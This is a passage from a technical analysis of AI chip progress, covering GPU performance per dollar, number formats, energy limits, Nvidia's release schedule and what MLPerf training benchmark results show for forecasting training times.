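| All GPUs (2.46 years) | 1.4× | 2.2× |
| GPUs used in AI research (2.07 years) | 1.5× | 2.5× |
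| Observed | 1.1× | 2.5× |

The trend for AI research GPUs was almost exactly right by the end of 2025, but partly by luck. The 2022 study used 32-bit speeds and weighted every model equally, regardless of sales. Almost all the observed growth also came in one jump. Performance per dollar rose about 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to the H100 and the closely related H200, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

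With growth this uneven, the measured rate depends heavily on when the data end. Fitting the same kind of trend to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, but stopping earlier, gives very different answers:

| Last quarter included | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | 7% | 10 years |
| Q4 2024 | 19% | 4.0 years |
| Q2 2025 | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Q4 2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

Even with the full data, the estimate depends on the method. Fitting a line to all the quarters gives growth of 49% a year, while comparing only the first and last gives 40%. The fitted line is steeper because performance per dollar was flat at first and then rose sharply. By late 2025, Blackwell chips accounted for 79% of spending, and performance per dollar rose by less than 3% in the final quarter. The 49% therefore reflects a single change of chip generation, and Epoch AI's 90% interval of 36% to 66%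 cannot be used to predict how often such changes will happen.

A comparison over a longer period gives some support for 49%. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300, a Blackwell product from 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, after inflation, and performs about 200 times as well. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar in nine years, or 49% a year. Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (2024), written for Epoch AI before the jump, gives the lower figure in its title. Del Sozzo and colleagues found 41% a year for 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since 2007, although they left out about a third of the chips because they had no price for them.

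Prices are the weakest part of all these estimates. Nvidia's large customers negotiate prices privately, and Epoch AI uses one representative price for most chips. For Google's TPUs, it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, because Google did not sell TPUs to others until recently. On that basis, the TPU v6e gave 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar in late 2025, compared with 2.3 times for the GB300. Much of that difference is Nvidia's profit margin, so performance per dollar could rise sharply if competition forced Nvidia to cut prices, even if the chips did not improve.

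### Where the extra speed came from

Three Nvidia chips show how the sources of speed have changed. Speeds are peak figures in trillions of operations per second.

| | P100 (2016) | H100 (2022) | B300 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 15.3 billion | 80 billion | 208 billion |
| Silicon | One die, 610 mm² | One die, 814 mm² | Two dies |
| Power | 300 W | 700 W | 1,100 W |
| 16-bit speed | 21 | 989 | 2,250 |
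| Speed in shortest format | 21 (16 bits) | 1,980 (8 bits) | 14,000 (4 bits) |

From the P100 to the H100, 16-bit speed grew 47-fold. The die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, became 1.33 times as large, each square millimetre held 3.9 times as many transistors, and the clock ran 1.24 times as fast. Together, these changes account for a factor of 6.5. The remaining factor of 7.2 came from doing more arithmetic per transistor in each clock cycle, mainly in matrix units.

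A matrix unit, which Nvidia calls a Tensor Core, saves energy by doing many multiplications per instruction. According to *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist (Dally, 2023), fetching and decoding an instruction and its data uses about 30 picojoules, while a single 16-bit multiplication and addition uses 1.5, so 95% of the energy in an ordinary core goes to overhead. The first Tensor Cores multiplied two 4×4 matrices with one instruction, which takes 64 multiplications and additions. This arithmetic uses about 110 picojoules and the overhead is still 30, so energy per multiplication falls by a factor of about 14. Overhead is then about a fifth of the total, so removing the rest of it would save only that much more.

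The gain from matrix units was therefore mostly a one-off, and researchers disagree about how to count it. Del Sozzo and colleagues put ordinary cores and matrix units in one series, because the two compete for space on a chip, and found that 16-bit speed grew 62% a year. Epoch AI keeps them in separate series and found 36% a year. The higher figure better describes what buyers got, but the lower one is safer for forecasting, since Nvidia can only introduce matrix units once.

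The B300 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits, but it has two dies instead of one, so each die is only about 14% faster. Nvidia could not make a single die much larger, because lithography machines cannot print one over 858 mm² and the H100 was already close to that. Joining two dies increases P in the time-to-train equation, but it improves performance per dollar much less, because two dies cost about twice as much to manufacture as one.

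Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* reports that the energy efficiency of leading chips has historically doubled every two years. From the H100 to the B300, however, 16-bit speed per watt rose by a factor of only 1.45 in three years, or 13% a year. Comparing each chip in its shortest number format gives a factor of 4.5, or 65% a year, so most of the recent gain in efficiency is available only to developers who can train with 4-bit numbers.

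Electricity still adds little to the cost of a chip. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that an H100 costing $30,000 would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Energy efficiency matters more where a data centre's power supply is fixed, because it then determines how many chips the data centre can run.

### Why halving the bits cannot continue

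Shorter numbers speed up a chip because they need smaller circuits and less data movement. The number of steps needed to multiply two numbers digit by digit grows with the square of their length, and so does the size of the circuit. In Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2, close to the predicted factor of 16. The energy needed to move numbers falls only in proportion to their length. In practice, each halving of the bits has usually doubled a chip's peak speed.

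The B300 is an exception, with a 4-bit speed 3.1 times its 8-bit speed. Nvidia gave more of this chip to 4-bit arithmetic, which appears to raise its Epoch AI score. The B300's speed times bits is 36,000 at 8 or 16 bits and 56,000 at 4 bits, and only the 4-bit figure puts it near the 200-fold advantage over the P100. For a developer who trains in 8 or 16 bits, the GB300's performance per dollar is closer to 1.5 times the H100's than 2.3 times, slightly worse than the earlier GB200's.

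Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings. Only two more are possible before a number has a single bit. Even if training still worked at that precision, the usual doubling of performance with each halving would give at most another factor of four, or about three and a half years of progress at 49% a year.

Training is unlikely to work that well, because numbers with few bits are imprecise. Four bits can represent 16 values, and two bits only four. Rounding 1.5 to a 4-bit integer gives 1 or 2, an error of 33%. Floating-point formats space their values more evenly in relative terms, and Dally shows that this can reduce the largest error to 13%.

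Engineers can also give each small group of numbers its own scale factor, so that the few available values cover that group's range. But an 8-bit factor shared by 16 numbers adds half a bit to each, which is an eighth more data at 4 bits and a quarter more at 2 bits. Training also changes each parameter by tiny amounts, and rounding erases any change smaller than half the distance to the next available value. Developers who train in 4 bits therefore usually keep a more precise copy of the parameters, which takes up the same amount of memory even when the other numbers get shorter.

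### Huang's law

In 2018 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that GPUs were improving 25-fold every five years, which is a doubling every 13 months, compared with two years for Moore's law. The name "Huang's law" has been used for different claims. *There's a new law going on* quotes Christopher Mims's much weaker version from the *Wall Street Journal* in 2020, in which AI chips "more than double in performance every two years".

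The weaker version is clearly true. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years. Over the five years from the V100, Nvidia's first GPU with Tensor Cores, to the H100, 16-bit speed grew 7.9-fold, well short of the 25-fold gain in Huang's own version. Switching to 8 bits brings the gain to 16-fold. It reaches 32-fold only by also counting sparsity, which few developers use in training. This feature skips multiplications by zero and doubles peak speed when at least two of every four parameters are zero.

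Dally attributed a 1,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2022, measured on running trained models, to four factors: 16x from number formats, 12.5x from complex instructions such as those for matrix units, 2.5x from better manufacturing and 2x from sparsity. These multiply to 1,000, but the split depends partly on how each improvement is classified. The H100 has five times as many transistors as the P100, which was released partway through that decade, so a factor of 2.5 for manufacturing over the whole period seems low. Dally probably credited many of the extra transistors to the formats and instructions that used them.

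By 2024 Nvidia claimed another 1,000-fold gain, from 19 trillion operations per second for the P100 in 2016 to 20,000 trillion for the Blackwell B200. Reducing precision from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of 4, sparsity for 2, and the second die for 2. The introduction of Tensor Cores in 2017 accounts for about 6.6. The remaining factor of 10 came in the seven years after 2017, a doubling every 2.1 years, which is almost exactly the pace of Moore's law.

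The 1,000-fold figure can still be correct, and customers who can use 4-bit numbers and sparsity benefit from both. But anyone who extends it into a forecast is assuming that Nvidia will keep finding one-off gains of the same size. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that even their own lower growth rates will continue, because so much of the growth came from shorter numbers and extra dies.

### Predicted ceilings

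Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) forecasts when GPUs will stop getting faster. Its model estimates a GPU's speed from its transistor size and number of processing cores, and was fitted to data on 1,948 GPUs. The model assumes that transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nm, roughly the size of a silicon atom. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each, down to a minimum of several hundred thousand. The median forecast dates for reaching these two limits were 2030 and 2033, with a final speed of between 10^14 and 10^15 operations per second.

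These figures are for 32-bit arithmetic without matrix units. Nvidia's L40 reached 9 × 10^13 in 2022, so the bottom of the range was only about 10% above a chip already on sale. The B300 reaches 1.4 × 10^16, 14 times the top of the range, but it does so with 4-bit matrix units, so it doesn't refute the model. The model leaves out the changes that have made AI chips faster since 2016, so its ceiling is of little use for forecasting training times.

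The dates are also doubtful, because Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured transistor size by the name of the manufacturing process. On imec's roadmap, the generation named after 0.7 nm still has gates 42 nm apart, so a limit based on the size of an atom cannot be used to predict when such names will run out. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu acknowledged that stacking circuits in layers could also get around their limit.

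Ho and colleagues estimated a ceiling on energy efficiency instead. Each operation has to switch some transistors and charge the wires between them:

energy per operation = N × (Q + C × L × V²)

N is the number of transistors switched, Q the energy to switch one, C the capacitance of a wire per metre, L the length of a wire and V the voltage. Ho and colleagues estimated ranges for the lowest achievable values, such as 0.1 to 0.6 V for the voltage, and sampled from them many times. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. Assuming that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the efficiency of the H100. They summarised the large uncertainty as room for a further 50- to 1,000-fold improvement.

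At 16 bits, the B300 is still about 140 times below the central estimate of the limit. Closing that gap would take until about 2040 at 40% improvement a year, or about 40 years at the recent rate of 13%. At 4 bits the gap is about 370 times, because the chip gains only a factor of 6 from the shorter format, while the square rule predicts 16. Physics therefore allows much more progress, but the rate since 2022 suggests that engineering and cost will slow chips down long before they reach this limit. The estimate excludes designs that recover the energy stored in transistors and wires, which could in principle exceed it.

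### Nvidia's yearly releases

In June 2024, Huang announced that Nvidia would release new AI chips every year: Blackwell in 2024, Blackwell Ultra in 2025, Rubin in 2026 and Rubin Ultra in 2027. The first three arrived in the promised years. Epoch AI's sales estimates begin in the last quarter of 2024 for the GB200 (Blackwell) and the second quarter of 2025 for the GB300 (Blackwell Ultra).

The release date of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems was in doubt for part of 2026. In July, Huang denied that manufacturing problems could delay them (Hsiao, 2026, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*). Shipments were beginning in August, and Nvidia expected the systems to bring in $20 billion that quarter, a fifth of its data-centre revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Shilov (2026) reported in November that they had done so, in *Nvidia's revenue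 hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. By then, several cloud companies, including Google and Microsoft, were running the systems, according to TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*.

Vendor roadmaps like this one are more reliable than the semiconductor roadmap of 2001, but their claims are much more modest. They cover products already in design for the next two or three years, and a date of "2026" allows a release at any time that year. Not every yearly release increases training speed. The B300 is no faster than the B200 at 16 bits, so developers who train in that format had to wait for Rubin to get a faster Nvidia chip.

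Buyers also take time to switch to new chips. The GB200 accounted for a fifth of spending on AI chips in its first quarter, and Blackwell products took a year to reach four-fifths. If Rubin follows the same path, most of its effect on average performance per dollar will come in 2027. The size of that effect depends on Nvidia's prices, and Shilov reports that the company is revising them for its next financial year because of rising costs.

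Rubin Ultra is the next test of Nvidia's schedule. In July 2026 Huang promised "giant amounts" of Rubin systems, and Nvidia said its roadmap was intact. But Huang did not address rumours that Kyber, a new rack design due in 2027, had slipped to 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

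## Training Llama 3.1 405B in MLPerf: where a shorter time comes from

MLPerf Training measures how long whole systems take to train a model, so its results depend on the network and the software as well as the chips. In June 2025, the fastest cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs finished the task that uses Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 27.33 minutes. A year later, the record was 7.07 minutes. That is 3.9 times as fast, but the cluster that set it had 3.3 times as many GPUs.

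### What the rules hold fixed

MLCommons, a consortium of more than 125 companies, universities and other organisations, publishes MLPerf results about twice a year. Each task specifies a model, a dataset and a quality target, and systems are scored on how long they take to reach the target. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) explains that the benchmark measures this time, rather than operations per second, because some changes make each training step faster but teach the model less. For example, an image-recognition model trained on batches of about 4,000 images needed 64 passes through the dataset, while batches of about 16,000 needed more than 80. Larger batches give a large cluster more work to divide among its processors, but in this example they raised the total computation by about 30%.

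The clock starts when the system first reads the training data and stops when the model reaches the target on held-out data. Starting up the cluster doesn't count. Under the rules Mattson and colleagues describe, submitters can also exclude up to 20 minutes spent preparing the model to run on the hardware, nearly three times the current Llama record.

Chance affects how quickly a model learns, so submitters run each task several times. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, they normally drop the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest, but scores on language tasks still vary by very roughly 5% either way. The Llama task is so expensive that MLCommons asks for only three runs and reports the median. Submitters also provide their code and logs for peer review before MLCommons publishes the results.

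Most entries are in the closed division, which is meant to compare hardware and software. Submitters choose their own chips, number formats and ways of dividing the work, but the model, the training method and the order of the data must be mathematically equivalent to a reference version. For the Llama task, MLCommons' *About MLPerf Training* says that most other settings have fixed values and that formulas based on the batch size determine the rest. If a model reaches the target in fewer passes than the reference version did with the same settings, MLCommons adjusts the score to match the expected number of passes.

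These rules hold training compute, C, nearly constant in the time-to-train equation, so a closed-division result mainly measures the number of chips, their speed and their utilisation, and leaves out most algorithmic progress.

The open division allows other models and training methods. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*, the computer maker HPE explains how it trained Llama 3.1 405B in this division on a single rack of Nvidia's GB300 system. The first run took 475 minutes. HPE then cut the warm-up, the early phase in which updates gradually get larger, to 150 steps, and the time fell to 158 minutes. When HPE also used a smaller batch, the time fell to 50 minutes.

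This is a 9.5-fold gain on the same hardware, more than twice the closed division's gain over the whole year. Little of it would carry over to a real training run, though. Warm-up can take up much of the benchmark, which lasts only a few hundred steps, but it barely matters in a full run, which has far more.

### A five-thousandth of a training run

MLCommons (2025) introduced the Llama task in version 5.0 of the benchmark to replace one based on the older GPT-3. The task is called pretraining, the phase in which a language model learns from large amounts of text, but it starts from the finished model that Meta released. The designers first tried starting from a version they had trained on 32 billion tokens, but that model was still unstable, and its results varied too much from run to run.

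Meta's finished model had nothing left to learn from the benchmark's dataset, a collection of English web pages, so the designers replaced its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. The new tokenizer, taken from another model, has a vocabulary with a quarter as many tokens, and the benchmark measures how long the model takes to adapt to it. MLCommons' smaller task, based on Llama 3.1 8B, starts from random parameters instead.

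The compute needed for the task can be estimated in two ways. In its instructions for reproducing a 512-GPU run, Nvidia specifies at most 450 steps, each with 896 sequences of 8,192 tokens, for a total of at most 3.3 billion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 405 billion parameters on that many tokens takes 8.0 × 10^21 FLOP. Nvidia also reports speeds of up to 1.96 × 10^15 FLOP per second per GPU, and 512 GPUs running at that speed for 121 minutes would do 7.3 × 10^21 FLOP. Meta's original training run used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much.

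### Three rounds in GPU-minutes

The table gives the main closed-division results for the Llama task, with GPU-minutes calculated from the other two columns. The companies that ran the systems reported the times, and Nvidia lists the MLCommons entry numbers for its figures.

| Round | System | Minutes | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5.0, June 2025 | 512 Blackwell | 121.1 | 62,000 |
| v5.0, June 2025 | 2,496 Blackwell | 27.33 | 68,200 |
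| v5.1, November 2025 | 2,560 Blackwell | 18.79 | 48,100 |
| v5.1, November 2025 | 5,120 Blackwell | 10 | 51,200 |
| v6.0, June 2026 | 4,096 Blackwell Ultra | 9.77 | 40,000 |
| v6.0, June 2026 | 8,192 Blackwell | 7.07 | 57,900 |

In November 2025, Nvidia announced that its 10-minute result was 2.7 times as fast as the best Blackwell entry of the previous round. The 2,560-GPU entry lets us split this gain into three parts. From June to November, the time on about 2,500 GPUs fell from 27.33 minutes to 18.79. The cluster was slightly larger in November, and after adjusting for that, throughput per GPU rose 42%. Doubling the cluster then reduced the time from 18.79 minutes to 10, compared with 9.4 under perfect scaling.

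| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| More GPUs (2,496 to 5,120) | 2.05 | 1.04 |
| More speed per GPU | 1.42 | 0.50 |
| Losses in the larger cluster | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| Total | 2.73 | 1.45 |

Even after subtracting the losses, the larger cluster accounted for 0.95 of the 1.45 doublings, or about 65%. The 42% improvement is well established. Nvidia also reports that its 5,120 GPUs reached 85% of the speed expected from perfect scaling of a 512-GPU system, which implies about 85 minutes on 512 GPUs, again 42% better than in June. The 6% loss from doubling the cluster is less certain because it is about as large as the normal variation between runs.

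Microsoft's Azure cloud division set the next record in June 2026. It used 60% more GPUs than Nvidia had in November and finished 1.41 times as fast, so total GPU-minutes rose by 13%. Each GPU did less work per minute, even after seven more months of software development.

Nvidia's figure of 2.7 also depends on leaving out the older Hopper chips. The fastest time in the June 2025 round was 20.8 minutes, so the record improved only 2.1-fold by November. That time was faster than any Blackwell entry, and Nvidia's H100 entries went up to 8,192 GPUs, according to xpu.pub's *Mario Kart with Llamas*, so it was probably set on 8,192 H100s. If so, the Hopper record and Azure's record used the same number of GPUs, and the 2.9-fold gain over the year came entirely from faster GPUs and better use of them. Measured from the largest Blackwell entry instead, the gain in speed per GPU over the same year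 was only 1.2-fold.

### New chips, 4-bit numbers and better software

The move from Hopper to Blackwell gave the largest gain per GPU. In the June 2025 round, 512 Hopper GPUs took 269 minutes and 512 Blackwell GPUs took 121, a factor of 2.2. Peak speed had risen by almost exactly as much, so Blackwell's utilisation was about the same as Hopper's, and most of the gain came from adding a second die to each GPU.

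Nvidia said in its statement to MLCommons that its GB300 systems, which use Blackwell Ultra, were up to 1.6 times as fast as the earlier GB200 with the same number of GPUs. That is the best result among several tasks, and Nvidia used entries from both v5.1 and v6.0 for the comparison, so some of the difference may come from newer software.

The gain on Llama 3.1 405B looks smaller. Training took the cloud company CoreWeave 40,000 GPU-minutes on 4,096 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. In the previous round, it took 48,100 GPU-minutes on a smaller cluster of ordinary Blackwell GPUs and 51,200 on a larger one, so the gain at equal size is about 1.25-fold, including any progress in software. The newer chip's peak 4-bit speed is 1.5 times as high. Nvidia also credits the chip's larger power budget and its larger memory, which allows fewer GPUs to share each copy of a model and so reduces the traffic between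 them.

Training with 4-bit numbers first appeared in the November 2025 round, when Nvidia used them for all its language models. Nvidia kept the last few steps at 8 bits to protect the model's accuracy. A Blackwell GPU can do twice as many operations per second with 4 bits as with 8, but speed per GPU rose by only 42%, and that gain includes the effect of other software improvements.

The new format speeds up matrix multiplication but not the rest of the work, such as moving data. If it doubled the speed of a share f of the original step, the new step would take 1 − f/2 of the old time. A 42% gain means the new step took about 70% of the old time, so f is about 59%. If the other improvements contributed anything, the share was smaller. A forecaster who assumed twice the peak speed would halve training time would have been far too optimistic.

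The closed rules treat the number format as part of the system, so anyone may use 4 bits if the model still reaches the target. This is a fair test of 4-bit training for a few hundred steps from a finished model. But Mattson and colleagues point out that the harm from lower precision may only become visible late in training, so the result is weaker evidence that 4-bit training works over trillions of tokens.

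The clearest measurement of software alone comes from a different model. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. In three months, Nvidia raised its training speed on the GB300 from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations per second per GPU, a factor of 1.27, without changing the chips. The engineers made several changes:

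- They let the GPUs run a whole training step without waiting for instructions from the ordinary processors, and merged many small operations. This gave more than 8%.
- They improved how the system sends tokens to the right sub-networks, which gave 5%.
- They overlapped communication with arithmetic, which gave 8%.
- They divided the layers more evenly between GPUs, which gave 4%.

These gains multiply to 1.27. Nvidia also switched part of the calculation from 16 bits to 8 but does not say how much that helped. Gains of this kind vary a lot between models. For example, the first change on the list made a smaller model, GPT-OSS 20B, 93% faster.

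Improving 1.27-fold every three months would mean 2.6-fold a year, but that pace cannot last long. The GB300's theoretical 8-bit peak is about 4,500 trillion operations per second, only 2.7 times the speed Nvidia has already reached. At the same pace, training would reach that limit in about a year, and real systems never reach it. DeepSeek-V3 was also new to the benchmark in June 2026, so Nvidia's engineers were probably still finding the easy improvements.

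### Why larger clusters waste more time

CoreWeave's DeepSeek-V3 results show the losses well because the company ran the same task on the same type of chip at three cluster sizes in a single round.

| GPUs | Minutes | GPU-minutes | Speedup from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | 11,300 | |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 12,700 | 1.79× |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 16,500 | 1.53× |

The second doubling achieved only about three-quarters of the ideal speedup, and the largest cluster used 46% more GPU-minutes than the smallest, so CoreWeave overstates the result when it calls this scaling near-linear. Training Llama 3.1 405B loses less efficiency as GPUs are added. In June 2025, CoreWeave, working with Nvidia and IBM, achieved 91% of the ideal speedup in going from 512 to 2,496 GPUs.

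In that 2,496-GPU entry, Nvidia split each copy of the model across 64 GPUs because it is too large for one. Nvidia divided the layers into eight successive groups, and within each group it divided the arithmetic four ways and the text two ways. These 64 GPUs constantly had to wait for each other's results, so the company kept each copy within one rack, where the connections are fastest. The cluster held 39 copies, each trained on different text. At every step, the copies combined the corrections they had calculated, and only this traffic had to travel between racks.

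Azure arranged its 8,192 GPUs similarly, with 64 in each of 128 racks. The connections inside a rack carry 1,800 GB per second per GPU, compared with 100 GB between racks, according to *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark at Extreme Scale* (azinheidarshenas, 2026). The slower connections added little time, because the GPUs could exchange corrections while still calculating others. Each step lasted about 1.27 seconds, and the GPUs spent only 0.02 seconds of it waiting for traffic between racks.

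If the network between racks took only 1.6% of each step, it does not explain why Azure used 13% more GPU-minutes than Nvidia had in November. One possible reason is that each copy of the model gets less work in a larger cluster. At 896 sequences per step, the eight copies in a 512-GPU system get 112 sequences each, but 128 copies would get only seven each.

The eight groups of layers work like an assembly line, so GPUs at the far end are idle until the first sequence reaches them. In a simple assembly line, they would be idle for 7 of every 119 time slots with 112 sequences, and for 7 of every 14 with seven sequences. Nvidia reduces the idle time by splitting each group into eight smaller pieces and alternating between them. In the ideal case, this cuts idle time to about 1% with 112 sequences and about 11% with seven.

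A larger batch keeps the GPUs busier, but the model may have to train on more text in total to reach the target, as in the image-recognition example. Azure compared 7,168 GPUs with 8,192, keeping the work per GPU constant so that the batch grew with the cluster, and found that the time per step changed by only 0.2%. This shows that the network can handle the extra GPUs, but not whether the number of steps falls in proportion as the batch grows.

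Azure and Nvidia also used different networks and may have tuned their systems differently, so the 13% cannot be attributed entirely to cluster size.

### What one result is worth to a buyer or forecaster

A buyer can use GPU-minutes to compare costs. Azure's record used 45% more GPU-minutes than CoreWeave's Blackwell Ultra entry, so the Blackwell Ultra system would be cheaper for a customer who pays by the hour unless each of its GPUs cost at least 45% more per hour. In November 2025, a cluster of 5,120 GPUs used only 6% more GPU-minutes than one of 2,560 and finished in little more than half the time.

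Such comparisons need to specify the exact system, because chips of the same generation can differ. The benchmarking company KRAI ran another MLPerf task on two kinds of Hopper system with equal numbers of GPUs. The system whose GPUs drew about 510 watts took 30–35% longer than the one whose GPUs drew about 700 watts, and KRAI attributed most of the gap to this difference in power.

The benchmark is less useful for predicting how long a full training run will take. Multiplying Azure's 7.07 minutes by 5,000 suggests that the same cluster could repeat Meta's whole training run in about 25 days. That assumes 4-bit training works throughout and nothing breaks, but a seven-minute test provides almost no evidence about breakdowns. If the run lost the same share of its time as Reflection's Beam did, it would take 32 days instead of 25.

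A forecaster can estimate a rate of improvement from two results on clusters of similar size, but not from a single result. That rate depends on what changed between the two. Speed per GPU rose 42% in five months, which would be 2.3-fold a year if it continued. But part of the gain came from halving the number of bits, which developers cannot keep doing.

Cluster size is even harder to extrapolate, because it depends on how many GPUs a company will set aside for a benchmark. Genkina reports in *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* that some entries for the older GPT-3 task used more than 10,000 GPUs. The largest entry in the first Llama round used 8,192, and so did the record a year later, although developers were building much larger clusters for real training runs that year. The Llama results are also a poor guide to how fast Nvidia's competitors are improving, since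 every result in the first round came from Nvidia chips.

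## MLPerf training times since 2018 as a basis for prediction

MLPerf has timed the training of AI models since 2018, which gives forecasters a much longer record than the three rounds of the Llama task. MLCommons uses that record to argue that AI training improves faster than Moore's law. The best times have fallen faster, but largely because companies entered bigger clusters, and growth in cluster size is hard to predict. A forecast extrapolated from the best language-model times of 2023 would have been wrong by a factor of nearly four within seven months.

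### How MLCommons compares MLPerf with Moore's law

The comparison charts relative speed over time, with a curve for each benchmark, based on the best result in each round, and a line for Moore's law. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025), each curve is scaled to start on the Moore's law line when the benchmark was introduced.

A benchmark from June 2023 therefore starts at about 4.8, the gain from doubling every two years since the first MLPerf results in December 2018. If training then becomes three times as fast, the curve rises to about 14, although nobody has measured a 14-fold gain. The gap between a curve and the Moore's law line is more informative than the curve's height because it compares progress on the benchmark with Moore's law over the same period.

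By June 2021, training speed on MLPerf had already improved more than Moore's law predicts. Kanter (2021), then MLCommons' executive director, put the gains at 6.8 to 11 times in *Challenges and Directions in ML System Performance*. *AI Training Is Outpacing Moore's Law* (2022), which BINUS University reposted from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, gives the same range for June 2021 and attributes only a little more than a doubling to denser transistors. Moore's law gives a similar factor of 2.4 for the two and a half years to June 2021.

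Extending the 2021 pace for another three years would have predicted a total gain of 68 to 195 times by June 2024. AIwire's *MLPerf Training 4.0* (2024) quotes Kanter's figure of slightly more than 50 times for that date. This was below the earlier trend but still far above the 6.7 times that Moore's law gives.

### What remains after adjusting for cluster size

Moore's law is about a single chip, whereas an MLPerf entry can use as many chips as a company can connect. Google's *TPU v4* (2023) notes that MLPerf would ideally compare systems of equal size, cost or power, but that its rules don't require this.

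Cluster size already had a large effect in the first two rounds, which were six months apart and used the same hardware. Mattson and colleagues found that the best results on 16 chips improved by an average of 1.3 times between the rounds, even though some quality targets were stricter. The number of chips used for the fastest results grew by an average of 5.5 times, partly because a rule change allowed a training method suited to very large batches.

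The third round, in July 2020, followed the same pattern. Silverton Consulting (2020) cites IEEE Spectrum's estimate that performance rose about 2.7-fold in a year. Google's time for ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, improved by almost exactly that much. But *Exploring the limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google used four times as many chips of the same type as the year before. Each chip therefore did about a third less useful work per minute.

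According to Kanter's slides, the largest systems grew by a factor of 4 to 64 over these first three rounds, depending on the benchmark, while new software made identical single machines up to 2.1 times as fast. Moore's law would give a speedup of 1.7 times over that period. Software alone could match that on the best benchmark, but the rest of the early lead over Moore's law required more chips or better ones.

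New chips also made training much faster. StatNano (2022), which reproduces another IEEE Spectrum article, reports that Nvidia's A100 was on average 2.5 times as fast in late 2022 as at its MLPerf debut in 2020, largely because of software. The newer H100 was 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been in 2020. Moore's law gives a factor of about 2.2 for the same period, so AI training outpaced it over those two years even per chip.

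Salvator reports in *Peak Training* that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs were up to 2.2 times as fast as Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, on language-model tasks. A Blackwell GPU has 2.6 times as many transistors as an H100, so Blackwell delivered slightly less speed per transistor than Hopper.

### The GPT-3 record of 2023

MLPerf's GPT-3 task, introduced in June 2023, is well suited to a hindcast, which is a forecast made with only the data available at a past date and then checked against what followed. All three record entries used the same chip, the H100. The times come from Nvidia.

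| Round | GPUs | Minutes | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3,584 | 10.9 | 39,100 |
| November 2023 | 10,752 | 3.92 | 42,100 |
| June 2024 | 11,616 | 3.4 | 39,500 |

The record training time fell by a factor of 2.8 in the five months to November 2023. At that pace it would have fallen by another factor of 4.2 in the following seven months, to 56 seconds. VentureBeat (2024) put the actual gain at a factor of up to 1.2, and the times in the table give a factor of 1.15.

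The first gain came entirely from a larger cluster. Nvidia used three times as many GPUs in November as in June and got 2.8 times the speed, so total GPU-minutes rose by 8%. In the next round, the cluster grew by only 8% and the speed per GPU by 7%, so each contributed about half of a small improvement. To reach 56 seconds without faster GPUs, Nvidia would have needed about 45,000 GPUs even with perfect scaling, compared with 24,576 in each of the clusters on which Meta trained its Llama 3 models that year.

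After describing the 2.8-fold gain to reporters, Kanter said, "I don't know if that's going to keep up," according to VentureBeat (2023).

A forecaster could have done much better in November 2023 by treating cluster size and speed per GPU separately. Nvidia had announced that entries with 512 and 768 GPUs were about 10% faster than in June, a pace that would give a 14% gain over the seven months to June 2024. VentureBeat also reported that Eos, the supercomputer Nvidia used, had 10,752 GPUs, so the record run had used the whole machine. Assuming no further growth in the cluster gives a forecast of 3.4 minutes for June 2024, which matches Nvidia's result. The match is partly luck, because the cluster did grow a little and the speed per GPU rose by less than 14%. But even assuming that Nvidia would use 50% more GPUs gives a forecast of about 2.3 minutes, which is much closer to the result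 than 56 seconds.

Nvidia interpreted the year's results more favourably. In the AIwire article, Dave Salvator, Nvidia's director of accelerated computing products, calls them "essentially linear scaling", since 3.2 times as many GPUs gave 3.2 times the speed. However, the two entries ran different software, and a year of improvements to it had made up for the efficiency lost by using more GPUs. In the June 2024 round, 512 GPUs finished the task in under an hour, using less than 31,000 GPU-minutes, while the largest cluster used 39,500. Each GPU in the largest cluster therefore did at most 78% as much useful work per minute as one in the 512-GPU cluster.

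### ResNet-50 and BERT

The same test on ResNet-50 covers a longer period and gives a worse forecast. Google's best time fell from about 77 seconds in July 2019 to 29 seconds in July 2020. If it had kept improving 2.67-fold a year, it would have reached 0.6 seconds by June 2024. Progressive Robot lists Nvidia's best time at that date as 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds, so the forecast was too low by a factor of about 20.

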